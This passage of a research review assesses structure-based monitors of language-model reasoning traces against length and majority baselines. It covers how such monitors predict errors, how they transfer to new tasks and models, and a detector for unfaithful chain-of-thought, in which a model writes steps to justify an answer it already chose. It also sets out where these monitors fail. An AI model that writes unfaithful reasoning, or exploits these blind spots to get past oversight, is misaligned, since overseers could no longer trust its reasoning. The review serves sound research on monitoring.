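Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 180 of the harder competition questions, with similar results for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek R1. But for Qwen, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced accuracy to zero. They suspect that Qwen had seen these questions in training. That doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that has memorised an answer should be able to give it briefly and correctly. Broken or empty outputs, which would also be very short, might be a better explanation.

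Feng and colleagues describe the selection experiment as causal evidence. It shows that choosing answers by the metric yields better ones, but it can't show that failed steps made any trace go wrong, because selection doesn't change the traces. Similarly, a team that chose the file with the fewest past changes would probably get one with fewer defects, but this wouldn't show that the changes caused defects.

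The other experiment did alter the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model, and had Claude find where a failed branch began and ended. They cut each trace off after the branch and had the model continue from there eight times. For comparison, they also had it continue with the branch deleted or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

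| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Replacing it with a summary gave most of that benefit in three of the four cases, although the summary still described the failed attempt. So the harm seems to come mostly from the branch's full text, which may make the model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

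The deletion experiment is much better causal evidence than the selection experiment, but every trace in it had ended in a wrong answer. Text from such traces is probably more misleading than average, so deleting almost any part and letting the model try again might help. Feng and colleagues could test this by deleting equally long stretches of ordinary steps, or by deleting failed branches from traces that had ended in right answers. If only deleting failed branches made a difference, the case for a causal effect would be strong.

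### Is the failed-step fraction really about shape?

The failed-step fraction depends partly on content, since Claude has to read the text to tell which steps failed, for example from the remark "Wait, that's wrong".

Feng and colleagues' other metrics, computed from the same graphs, give a rough idea of how much the shape contributes. Many of them, such as the average number of links out of a step and the share of steps on some path to the answer, don't depend on which steps Claude marked as failed. All were much weaker predictors than the failed-step fraction, and most were significant only in mathematics. The most consistent was depth, the length of the shortest path from problem to answer. In nearly all models, deeper mathematics traces were more often right.

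If the useful information is the model's own statement that something went wrong, a program might find much of it without building a graph. Wang counted words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". In the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more of these per 1,000 characters than right ones, after controlling for length, puzzle and model. In the task about relations, wrong traces contained more repetition. A count of such words would be an easily computed baseline for the failed-step fraction, and a harder one to beat than length.

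### How much does the whole graph add?

Banfi and colleagues trained a classifier on whole graphs and compared it with simpler predictors on the same data. They used the 545 traces from the small DeepSeek model answering questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. In each of 11 random splits, they set aside 100 traces for testing and used the rest for training and tuning.

The table shows average accuracy, with standard deviations across the splits. The last column is a rough standard error for the difference in accuracy between each predictor and the full graph. It corrects for the overlap between splits but treats two predictors' scores on the same split as unrelated. If the predictors tend to score lower on the same test sets, the real uncertainty is smaller.

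| Predictor | Accuracy | Gap to full graph | Rough standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple graph statistics | 60.5% ± 4.5 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| Length alone | 65.9% ± 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Graph without link types | 66.1% ± 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues' tree | 68.2% ± 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Averaged step and link features | 68.4% ± 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Full graph | 70.5% ± 2.3 | | |

Only the 10-point gap between the full graph and simple graph statistics is clearly larger than the noise. The full graph's lead over length is about twice its standard error, which is borderline. Chance could easily explain its leads over the tree and over a predictor that averages step and link features without following the connections between them.

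Results from two other models strengthen the evidence that structure predicts errors better than length. For a larger DeepSeek model, predictions based on length were 57.6% accurate, those based on the tree 62.9% and those based on the graph 65.4%. For Xiaomi's MiMo, the figures were 61.4%, 63.0% and 64.8%. The order was the same each time, so the graph probably does predict better than length, by between three and eight points.

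The simple graph statistics are the closest equivalent to McCabe's metric, since they summarise the number of steps and links, their density, and how many links each step has. They predicted errors no better than length did, and probably worse, so any advantage of a reasoning graph would have to come from its other features.

The link types, which Llama assigns based on the text of the steps, seem to be more important. When Banfi and colleagues hid the types but kept the links and their strengths, accuracy fell to 66.1%, almost the same as with length alone. The graph's advantage over length may therefore come mostly from the content Llama used to assign the types.

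This comparison is noisy as well. Hiding only the "inference" type reduced accuracy to 63.0%, which is lower than the accuracy with all the types hidden. A classifier has no obvious reason to do worse with more information, so differences of three or four points between versions don't mean much. Adding a numerical summary of each step's text also reduced accuracy, to 64.8%. A classifier trained on fewer than 450 traces can easily overfit when it gets many more inputs, so this doesn't show that content is useless.

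The baselines also don't include a majority baseline. In a separate analysis, the full graph had a macro F1 of 0.62 for the same model, well below its accuracy of 70.5%. This suggests that one outcome was more common, so a majority baseline would have scored above 50%.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They compared their trees with length for five models on four benchmarks. The table shows averages over the five models and the smallest and largest lead for any one model.

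| Benchmark | Length | Tree | Range of leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 0.05 to 1.8 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1% | 78.4% | 1.8 to 11.9 points |
| GPQA (science) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 3.3 to 6.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 7.2 to 15.2 points |

The tree's lead over length was larger on benchmarks where length was a worse predictor. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, length was already about 81% accurate and the tree added almost nothing. Each test set had about 400 traces, so chance alone can change an accuracy by about two points. That could explain the tree's lead on LiveCodeBench, but its lead on MMLU-Pro is much larger.

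Some of the tree's advantage may come from the classifier recognising questions. Jiang and colleagues collected about 16 attempts at each of 167 programming problems, and also sampled repeatedly on the other benchmarks. They don't say whether they kept all attempts at the same question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier could learn that a certain kind of tree belongs to a question the model usually gets wrong.

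The trees contain a lot of information about the question. In another test, a classifier distinguished mathematics traces from science traces with 84% accuracy using the trees, compared with 50% using length. Splitting the data by question would show how much of the trees' lead over length remains when the classifier can't recognise individual questions.

### Choosing among several answers

Attempts at the same question share its difficulty, so choosing among them is a good test of whether structure reveals anything besides difficulty. Banfi and colleagues had the small DeepSeek model answer MMLU-Pro questions five times each. Choosing randomly gave the right answer 43.2% of the time, and perfect choices would have given it 68.3% of the time. Choosing with the graph classifier gave it 54.5% of the time, achieving nearly half of the possible improvement over random choice.

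It also did better than two trained reward models (language models that score an answer or its steps by reading the text), which reached 50.8% and 47.1%. The best method without a graph combined a reward model with the model's own uncertainty and came within 2.9 points. Adding uncertainty to the graph's score raised accuracy to 56.1%. The graph's scores correlated only weakly with uncertainty (−0.16), but their correlation with length was above 0.4, so part of the graph's success may come from selecting short traces.

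These results come from the roughly 180 questions (30% of 600) held back for testing, so a lead of 2.9 points is about five questions.

None of the methods that Banfi and colleagues compared was a majority vote, which simply takes the most common answer. Feng and colleagues didn't compare their metrics with one either. Jiang and colleagues did, on mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly at least twice in ten attempts:

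| How to choose from ten attempts | DeepSeek 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace | 56.7% | 55.9% |
| Best tree | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| Vote weighted by tree score | 82.5% | 71.2% |

Choosing the answer with the highest-scoring tree was much more accurate than choosing the one with the shortest trace, but less accurate than an unweighted vote. Weighting the vote by tree scores raised accuracy by two percentage points for one model and not at all for the other. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 97 and 59 questions, so the two-point gain is only two questions.

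Structure may be more useful when voting is impractical, as it can be for programming problems. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so there may be no most common answer. Picking the trace with the best tree gave a correct program 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek and 52.6% for QwQ, each about five points more than picking the shortest trace. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 65 and 57 problems, so each lead would be three problems.

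### Does any structural metric add to length?

A metric that doesn't correlate with length could add information even if it predicts errors less well than length does. Flow efficiency, which measures how concentrated the reasoning is, may be such a metric. In 85 traces from three models that had solved the Tents puzzle, Berdoz and colleagues found no significant correlation between flow efficiency and token count (−0.05, 95% interval −0.23 to 0.13).

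That average combines models with different patterns. For Qwen3, longer traces were significantly less efficient, with a correlation of −0.40. DeepSeek had almost the same correlation, but with only 20 traces it wasn't significant. For Kimi, the correlation was slightly positive. Efficiency and length therefore seem unrelated overall partly because the models' patterns cancel out.

Berdoz and colleagues also measured what share of each trace's checkable claims were true. That share correlated at 0.37 with efficiency and −0.58 with the number of tokens, so length was the better predictor. They attribute the correlation with length to difficulty, since larger puzzles lead to longer traces and more mistakes. But the correlation with tokens was still between −0.32 and −0.77 among puzzles of the same size, so puzzle size can't be the whole explanation.

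However, efficiency does seem to add some predictive power beyond length. The table that gives these two correlations also reports a correlation of −0.12 between efficiency and tokens. Calculated from those three figures, the partial correlation between efficiency and the share of true claims, controlling for tokens, is still 0.37. Length alone accounts for 33% of the variance in that share, and length and efficiency together account for 42%.

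This is better evidence for structure than a comparison of two separate accuracies, because it measures what structure adds once we know the length. But models had solved all 85 puzzles, so the result is about mistakes along the way, not wrong answers. Berdoz and colleagues also compared 10 failed traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes. Average efficiency was 0.055 for the failures and 0.127 for the successes. The failed traces also had graphs that were 52% larger, and with only 10 of them, we can't tell how much efficiency predicts beyond what size does.

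### Which errors does structure miss?

The structure of reasoning is a poor predictor of mistakes within a single step. Banfi and colleagues trained a second classifier to judge steps, using labels from GPT-5 Mini, which had seen the correct solution. The classifier identified 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, while guessing would identify about half of each. But it identified only 7.9% of steps with a clear error, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim, and 7.0% of steps that were partly wrong.

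The trace about numbers divisible by 4 or 6 shows why. Step 4 wrongly says that a number divisible by both is a multiple of 24, and step 6 correctly says that it is a multiple of 12. Both steps use only step 1 and lead to a sum, so they have the same links. A classifier given only those links can't identify the wrong step. A reader can find it by checking 12, which is divisible by both 4 and 6 but isn't a multiple of 24. Redundancy is different because it depends on how a step relates to the others, and a graph records those relations.

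The figures of 7% and 8% may understate how well structure predicts errors. If erroneous steps are rare, a classifier can get most steps right by almost never predicting an error, even if it scores erroneous steps somewhat higher than correct ones. An AUROC would show whether it does. Banfi and colleagues found that erroneous steps were about seven percentage points more likely than correct ones to come before a step they depended on, which is a weak sign that the classifier might score them higher.

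Jiang and colleagues found the same limit in whole traces. Some traces had a sound structure but a wrong answer, because the model had misread the question, miscalculated or misapplied a condition. Others had a poor structure but a right answer, because the model had guessed, tried every possibility or corrected itself at the last moment. A structure-based monitor would tend to miss the errors in the first group and wrongly flag the second.

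These misses may matter more as models improve. Jiang and colleagues point out that their method works partly because current models often reason in a disorganised way, and they expect it to become less useful if traces become more orderly. If a model reasons in a more orderly way but still miscalculates, this kind of monitor could detect fewer of its errors.

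## Do structure-based monitors work on other tasks and other models?

Structure-based monitors usually lose much of their accuracy on a new kind of task, and sometimes they do no better than guessing. There is less evidence on new models. A monitor trained on another model's traces can do almost as well as one trained on the model's own, but some models' traces are hard to classify no matter which traces the monitor was trained on. As with defect prediction, simple baselines often do as well as the monitor.

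### Arithmetic, Boolean logic and word problems

Zhao and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on one task work on others. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", evaluate arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and solve word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. For each task, they trained a classifier to find wrong steps from the steps' attribution graphs and tested it on the other two. The table gives the AUROCs.

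| Trained on | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Boolean logic | | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | |
| All three tasks | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline (untrained) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

On arithmetic, the classifier trained on Boolean logic achieved 46% of the advantage over guessing of a classifier trained on arithmetic itself, and the one trained on GSM8K achieved only 12%. Both did worse than "energy", a score computed from the model's raw output values. The only transfer that beat the best untrained baseline was from arithmetic to Boolean logic, by a small margin.

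Two of the AUROCs are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The 0.458 on Boolean logic could easily be chance. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps are wrong, so a test set with a fifth of the steps would have about 50 wrong ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The small lead over the baseline could be chance for the same reason. The 0.444 on GSM8K is less likely to be chance, because 6.6% of the steps there are wrong. It may be a real reversal, as with the defect predictor that Kamei and colleagues trained on Bugzilla and tested on Maven-2.

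Poor transfer would greatly increase a reviewer's work. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier trained on arithmetic has to flag 37% of the correct ones. The classifier trained on Boolean logic has to flag 73%, and the one trained on GSM8K 92%, almost as many as random flagging would. Even at 37%, about 97% of the flags would be false alarms when only 1.2% of steps are wrong.

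The comparison is slightly unfair to the classifiers because the table shows, for each task, only the best of the ten baselines that Zhao and colleagues tried. Energy was the best baseline on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its AUROC on Boolean logic was only 0.511, so a team with a new task wouldn't know which baseline to trust either.

A classifier trained on all three tasks nearly matched the local result on arithmetic and slightly exceeded it on GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several tasks' errors at once. But the training data includes steps from the task in the test set, so this doesn't test the classifier on an unseen task. To find out whether varied training data helps with a new task, researchers would have to train on two tasks and test on the third.

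Pooling worked less well on Boolean logic, where it recovered only 59% of the local classifier's advantage over guessing. The pooled classifier probably had about 200 wrong Boolean steps to learn from, compared with about 1,500 wrong arithmetic ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns in the graph. But transfer could also be poor because the normal range of the features shifts between tasks, much as a complexity cut-off fails when every file in a new project scores twice as high. A correct step in a word problem may activate more features than a correct step in Boolean logic. The published AUROCs don't distinguish between these explanations.

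They also don't show how well the features describing the graph's shape transfer, because the classifier uses much more than shape. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features that describe density, hubs and path lengths, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell to 0.883 when they removed the measures of how active and influential the internal features were. The shape features might transfer better or worse than the rest, but we can't tell which from a classifier that combines them.

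The baselines also omit a step's length and its position in the trace. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first wrong one, so a wrong step is always the last in its trace and may tend to come later than a right one. Later steps follow more text, which could affect the graph. A position baseline would show how much of the 0.925 comes from position.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

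Attribution graphs can also help detect unfaithful reasoning, which is text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may settle on an answer and then write steps to justify it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan et al., 2026) presents a detector for this. For each sentence of the reasoning, the detector traces the computation behind a few informative tokens and separately records the model's internal representation of the sentence. It then builds one graph from the computations and another from the representations, with the sentences as nodes in both, and flags the reasoning if the two graphs differ too much.

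The detector was tested on traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions came from four data sets, covering logic, common misconceptions, biology and algebra. When it was trained and tested on the same data set, the detector was between 69% and 78% accurate.

Shen and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the F1 score of a detector trained on a different data set by the F1 score of a detector trained on the target data set. Training on biology and testing on logic gave a ratio of 1.04, so the detector trained on biology did slightly better than the one trained on logic. The ratio was 0.91 from misconceptions to logic and 0.83 from biology to misconceptions, but most ratios involving algebra were below 0.5.

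These ratios make transfer look better than it is, because flagging every trace already gives a fairly high F1. On the logic questions, another method that Shen and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 52.9% and an F1 of 0.594, which is only possible if at least 34% of the traces are unfaithful. Flagging everything would then have an F1 of at least 0.51. The detector trained on misconceptions had about 0.55. On the misconceptions data, the same calculation gives at least 0.57 for flagging everything, compared with about 0.59 for the detector trained on biology. Only the transfer from biology to logic, with an F1 of about 0.63, is clearly better than this baseline. (The calculation assumes that all the methods faced a similar mix of traces.)

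Faithfulness and correctness are different, since a model's stated reasoning can accurately describe a mistaken calculation. But both studies used attribution graphs from the same model, and transfer between mathematics and most other tasks was poor in both.

### Coding problems chained together

A monitor may also have to handle harder versions of a familiar task. Fang and colleagues tested this by chaining programming problems. A single problem might be to work out what a Python function returns for a given input. The two-problem version feeds that function's output into a second function, and the three-problem version adds a third.

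They used three benchmarks: CRUXEval (predicting a function's output), SAFIM (filling in a missing block of code), and CodeLingua (translating code into another programming language). The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For each model and benchmark, they trained a classifier on 80% of the single-problem traces and tested it on the other 20% and on the chained-problem traces. The classifier, described earlier, combines the shape of a tree with features of the text.

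Fang and colleagues report accuracy but no majority baseline, so the table includes one calculated from how often each model solved the problems. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the single CRUXEval problems, so always predicting that its answer is right would be about 94% accurate. For CodeLingua, the calculation averages the study's three language pairs.

| Model and benchmark | Classifier: one, two and three problems | Majority baseline: one, two and three problems |
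|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, CRUXEval | 88%, 75%, 73% | 94%, 79%, 79% |
| QwQ, CRUXEval | 89%, 77%, 74% | 83%, 75%, 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SAFIM | 79%, 83%, 81% | 69%, 83%, 84% |
| QwQ, SAFIM | 79%, 74%, 71% | 51%, 87%, 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, CodeLingua | 73%, 75%, 76% | 78%, 77%, 74% |
| QwQ, CodeLingua | 68%, 68%, 65% | 64%, 53%, 63% |

Some of the classifiers clearly work on single problems. The largest lead over the majority baseline was on SAFIM with QwQ, where right and wrong answers were about equally common and the classifier was 79% accurate. But on chained problems, the classifier beat the baseline by more than three percentage points in only one of twelve tests.

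The calculation assumes that the test traces contain right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the benchmark results. Fang and colleagues don't state the mix, but their scores from a related experiment allow a check. They give the F1 for right answers, the F1 for wrong answers, and an average of the two weighted by how common each is. The share of wrong answers is therefore

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{weighted}}}{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}$$

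For DeepSeek-R1 on pairs of CRUXEval problems, this gives (0.88 − 0.71) / (0.88 − 0.07), or 21%, and the model failed on 21% of those problems. The two figures are within three percentage points of each other in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of problems. In the other three, the F1 scores are too close for the calculation to work. The main experiment probably had a similar mix, since it used the same benchmarks and models.

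The one large lead on chained problems, on CodeLingua with QwQ, may mostly reflect the target language rather than the reasoning. QwQ solved most single translations into C but only 42% of those into Fortran. A rule that always predicts success for C and failure for Fortran would be 69%, 68% and 63% accurate for one, two and three problems, about the same as the classifier. The classifier's features include an indicator for Fortran, which was among the most important for DeepSeek-R1, and other features could also reveal the language.

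A classifier that is less accurate than the majority baseline might still rank wrong answers above right ones, which an AUROC would show. The baseline also has an advantage, since it is given the more common outcome at each level. On SAFIM, DeepSeek-R1 solved 69% of single problems but only 17% of pairs, so a predictor that kept predicting success would be 17% accurate on pairs. The classifier was 83% accurate, so it must have flagged at least two thirds of those traces. This shows that it detected that the model was failing much more often, although it was no more accurate than flagging every trace.

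Longer traces could explain such a shift, so Fang and colleagues tested classifiers that use only nine length-related features. For QwQ, these classifiers were much less accurate than the full classifier on chained problems from both SAFIM and CRUXEval, and on CRUXEval the gap grew with the number of chained problems. So length alone is not a reliable substitute for the full classifier on harder problems.

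Removing the ten tree features and keeping the other 44 clearly hurt accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on SAFIM, but Fang and colleagues report no such losses for the other five combinations of model and task. Much of the classifier's advantage over length may therefore come from its other text features, such as the variety of a trace's vocabulary, rather than from the tree. For QwQ on SAFIM, the full classifier had a large advantage over length but still did much worse than the majority baseline.

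Fang and colleagues also trained one classifier on a sample of traces from all benchmarks and all levels. They report no substantial gain from including chained problems, but for QwQ, accuracy on three-problem chains rose from 71% to 88% on SAFIM and from 65% to 88% on CodeLingua. For DeepSeek-R1 on single CRUXEval problems, this classifier was 94% accurate but identified none of the wrong answers.

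Finally, they tried using the structural features to repair mistakes. They retried traces that were known to be wrong and unusual on at least one of the common predictive features, using a prompt that drew on those features. On CRUXEval, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 single problems, 11 of 51 pairs and 10 of 66 three-problem chains. The retries covered only wrong answers, so they couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, as a real monitor's false alarms might. They also weren't compared with ordinary second attempts, which might have fixed many of the same mistakes.

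### Length and confidence on new benchmarks

Length needs no training, so it might seem safer than a classifier on new tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested length and other simple signs of confidence on eight open-weight models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. None of these signals uses a reasoning graph, but the study shows how well length, the main baseline, transfers.

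Each of the eight models answered 1,171 problems eight times. Althoubi treated MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, as the familiar benchmark and four others as new, two of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, length predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. On the new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower, depending on the model. Length was the only one of four representative signals that got worse for all eight models.

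Even after these losses, length had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.78, which is better than most of the transferred classifiers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because length was tested on whole answers and the classifiers on single steps. The loss seems to depend more on the format of the questions than on whether they are new. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, including the new competitions, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

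Multiple-choice questions are harder for any monitor because a model can guess right. A lucky guess and an unlucky one can follow identical reasoning, so nothing in the trace distinguishes them. Althoubi calculates the highest AUROC a signal could reach if a model either knows the answer or guesses at random:

$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c} \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

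Here a is the model's accuracy, c is the chance of guessing right, and K is the share of questions it can answer without guessing. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, was 38.6% accurate on four-option science questions. That makes K 0.18, so more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect signal would rank its other right answers above all the wrong ones but could do no better than chance on the lucky guesses, for an AUROC of 0.735. The best simple signal, agreement among the eight answers, had an AUROC of 0.605. A drop from 0.90 on mathematics to 0.70 on such questions may therefore reflect lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from wrong answers, rather than a failure to transfer.

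Combining signals didn't improve transfer. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six signals, including length and agreement, on MATH-500. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the gain disappeared (−0.0003).

A signal's meaning can also change within one model. In the combinations of signals fitted for Qwen3 8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that the model commits to an answer while reasoning, before it writes the answer down, so a high probability reflects commitment more than correctness. The weight changed sign only in the 8B model; in Qwen3 32B, it was negative in both modes.

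The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because each weight comes from a combination with five other signals. A negative weight means that among answers similar on the other signals, such as agreement and length, a higher probability went with more errors. On its own, a higher probability could still go with fewer errors, just as a class metric can correlate positively with defects overall but negatively when size is held constant. The weights also come from a single fit per model, without uncertainty intervals.

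Raw counts of hedging words mostly reflected length, so they would be nearly the same baseline as length itself. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi controlled for length. However, Wang found more hesitation per 1,000 characters in wrong traces on visual puzzles, so the rate of hedging may add some information on some tasks.

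These signals also failed to improve majority voting. Althoubi used each of six signals, and the fitted combination, to give some of the eight answers more weight in the vote. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so it may still have a very small benefit. Jiang and colleagues' tree scores fit this pattern, changing the result of a vote by at most two questions. Structure might still do better than the signals in these 280 tests, but it would have to switch more votes to the right answer.

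Better models leave less for such a method to correct. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Averaged over benchmarks and model sizes, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. A plain vote already succeeds almost always on the other problems. Reasoning also made the wrong answers more alike, so a wrong answer was more likely to win the vote on the problems that were still hard. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting fixed about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500 in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

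### Training on one model, testing on another

A monitor's cut-offs can fail on a new model, or on the same model with different settings, even if the signal they use still predicts errors. Qwen3 8B averaged 5,251 tokens per problem on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 1,200 with it off. Length predicted errors about equally well in both modes, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.84. But a rule that flags traces above 3,000 tokens would probably flag most traces with reasoning on and few with it off.

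Banfi and colleagues tested whether a classifier of whole reasoning graphs transfers between models. They used traces from two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and from Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo. The DeepSeek models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, while MiMo learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. All three answered science questions from GPQA, so the test doesn't cover transfer between tasks. The table gives macro F1 scores.

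| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.620 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.458 |
| MiMo 7B | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.515 |

Random guessing scores about 0.50. If a predictor flags traces at random, at the same rate as wrong answers occur, each class's F1 equals its share of the traces, and the two shares average 0.50. The majority baseline scores lower.

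The classifier trained on MiMo scored 0.607 on DeepSeek 7B, close to the 0.620 scored by the classifier trained on DeepSeek itself. The DeepSeek classifier scored 0.500 on MiMo, no better than guessing. Similarly, a defect predictor trained on Firefox worked on Internet Explorer, but one trained on Internet Explorer did not work on Firefox. Banfi and colleagues suggest that MiMo's training gives its reasoning a wider variety of structures, so a classifier trained on MiMo also learns the patterns it needs for DeepSeek.

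A simpler explanation is that errors in MiMo's traces are hard to predict from any training data. Even the classifier trained on MiMo's own traces scored only 0.515. The average score in the table varies by 0.11 depending on which model is tested (0.600, 0.563 and 0.491), but only by about 0.02 depending on which model supplied the training data. Training on MiMo itself would have recovered only 0.015 of the drop from 0.620 to 0.500, so transfer does not explain most of the drop.

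The low score on MiMo also weakens some of the earlier evidence for reasoning graphs. The graph was more accurate than length on MiMo's traces, at 64.8%, but its macro F1 was 0.515. Both scores are possible only if roughly 59% or more of the traces had the same outcome. Always predicting that outcome would then have been at most about six points less accurate than using the graph, and possibly more accurate.

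The graphs transferred better than Jiang and colleagues' trees in five of the six tests between different models, but often by small margins. The largest margin was 0.041, from MiMo to DeepSeek 7B. With about 100 test traces per split, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance. (The paper's text gives 0.578 as the graph's score from DeepSeek 7B to 14B, but the results table lists that figure as the tree's score from 14B to 7B.)

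The classifier also needs some setup before it can be used on a new model, because Banfi and colleagues divide each model's traces with a separate list of marker words. The test therefore measures how well the classifier transfers after researchers have adapted the graphs to the new model.

Althoubi's combinations of confidence signals transferred better between models. A combination fitted on one family of models and tested on another usually had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for a family's own combination. The exception was fitted on Gemma 3 and tested on Qwen3, and had an AUROC of 0.73. Much of this success probably comes from agreement between repeated answers, which had the largest weight in every model. A monitor can't measure that agreement from a single trace.

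The predicted probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. The combination fitted on Gemma 3 ranked answers from Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, nearly as well as the combination fitted on Olmo 3 itself. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the Olmo 3 combination. A reviewer who checked every answer with a predicted risk of error above 20% would therefore read far too many traces or far too few. Defect predictors have the same problem when a new project has a different defect rate.

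The failed-step fraction may avoid some of these problems because it is a simple score that needs no training on labelled answers. It was consistently linked with wrong answers in all ten models that Feng and colleagues tested, which is the best evidence so far that a structural metric's link with errors keeps the same direction across models. But that result comes from comparing attempts at the same question, so it doesn't show that one cut-off would suit different models or questions of different difficulty.

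### Larger models, longer traces and agents

The models in these transfer tests all came out by the end of 2025, and most have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger, but Fang and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers for it on its own traces, so their results cover harder tasks for a large model but not transfer from a small model to a large one.

None of these tests involved agents, which work on a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's record contains commands and their results as well as reasoning. A failed command may be a sensible way to find something out, so the failed-step fraction could be high even in good work. A classifier trained on answers to exam questions has no such records in its training data, and the poor transfer between arithmetic and word problems suggests that it would perform poorly on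 them, though this is not direct evidence.

Long records would also strain the current methods. When Shen and colleagues ran Zhao and colleagues' method on their four data sets, an 80-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory on two of them. Shen and colleagues' own detector needed about half as much memory because it traces only selected tokens. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an outside reviewer can't use them on a closed model.

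Reasoning graphs built from text don't need that access, but the time needed to build them grows quickly with the length of the trace. A trace with 1,000 steps has about 264 times as many pairs of steps to label as the average trace in Banfi and colleagues' main data set. At the same speed per pair, labelling it would take about ten hours instead of 2.3 minutes. In their data, labelling time grew more slowly than the number of pairs, and if that trend continued, the longer trace would take about an hour and a half. Banfi and colleagues consider the method suitable for analysing finished traces, but of limited use for monitoring a model as it works.

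## Which lessons from code carry over to reasoning, and how should a monitor be tested?

Two lessons from code carry over well to reasoning. A structural metric may measure little more than size, and its link with errors may hold only in the settings where researchers found it. Code is a poorer guide to how quickly researchers can settle these questions, because they can run experiments on reasoning that would be far too expensive with human programmers.

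The argument from code to reasoning has three premises:

1. The structure of code predicts defects within a project largely because it tracks size, and the predictions often get worse on other projects.
2. Reasoning traces share the features of code that produce this pattern.
3. Reasoning does not differ from code in any way that would break the pattern.

If all three are true, we should expect structure-based monitors to track length and to fail often on new tasks and new models.

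The evidence about code is good, but even a close analogy would predict only the direction of the change in a monitor's performance, not its size, because the losses on new projects varied so widely. Wrong defect labels, a problem specific to code, also distorted some of the scores.

### What reasoning shares with code

In both fields, structure is a proxy for correctness. Cyclomatic complexity is the same whether a condition is right or wrong, and the links in a reasoning graph can be the same whether a step is right or wrong. Structure can therefore only identify circumstances in which mistakes are common.

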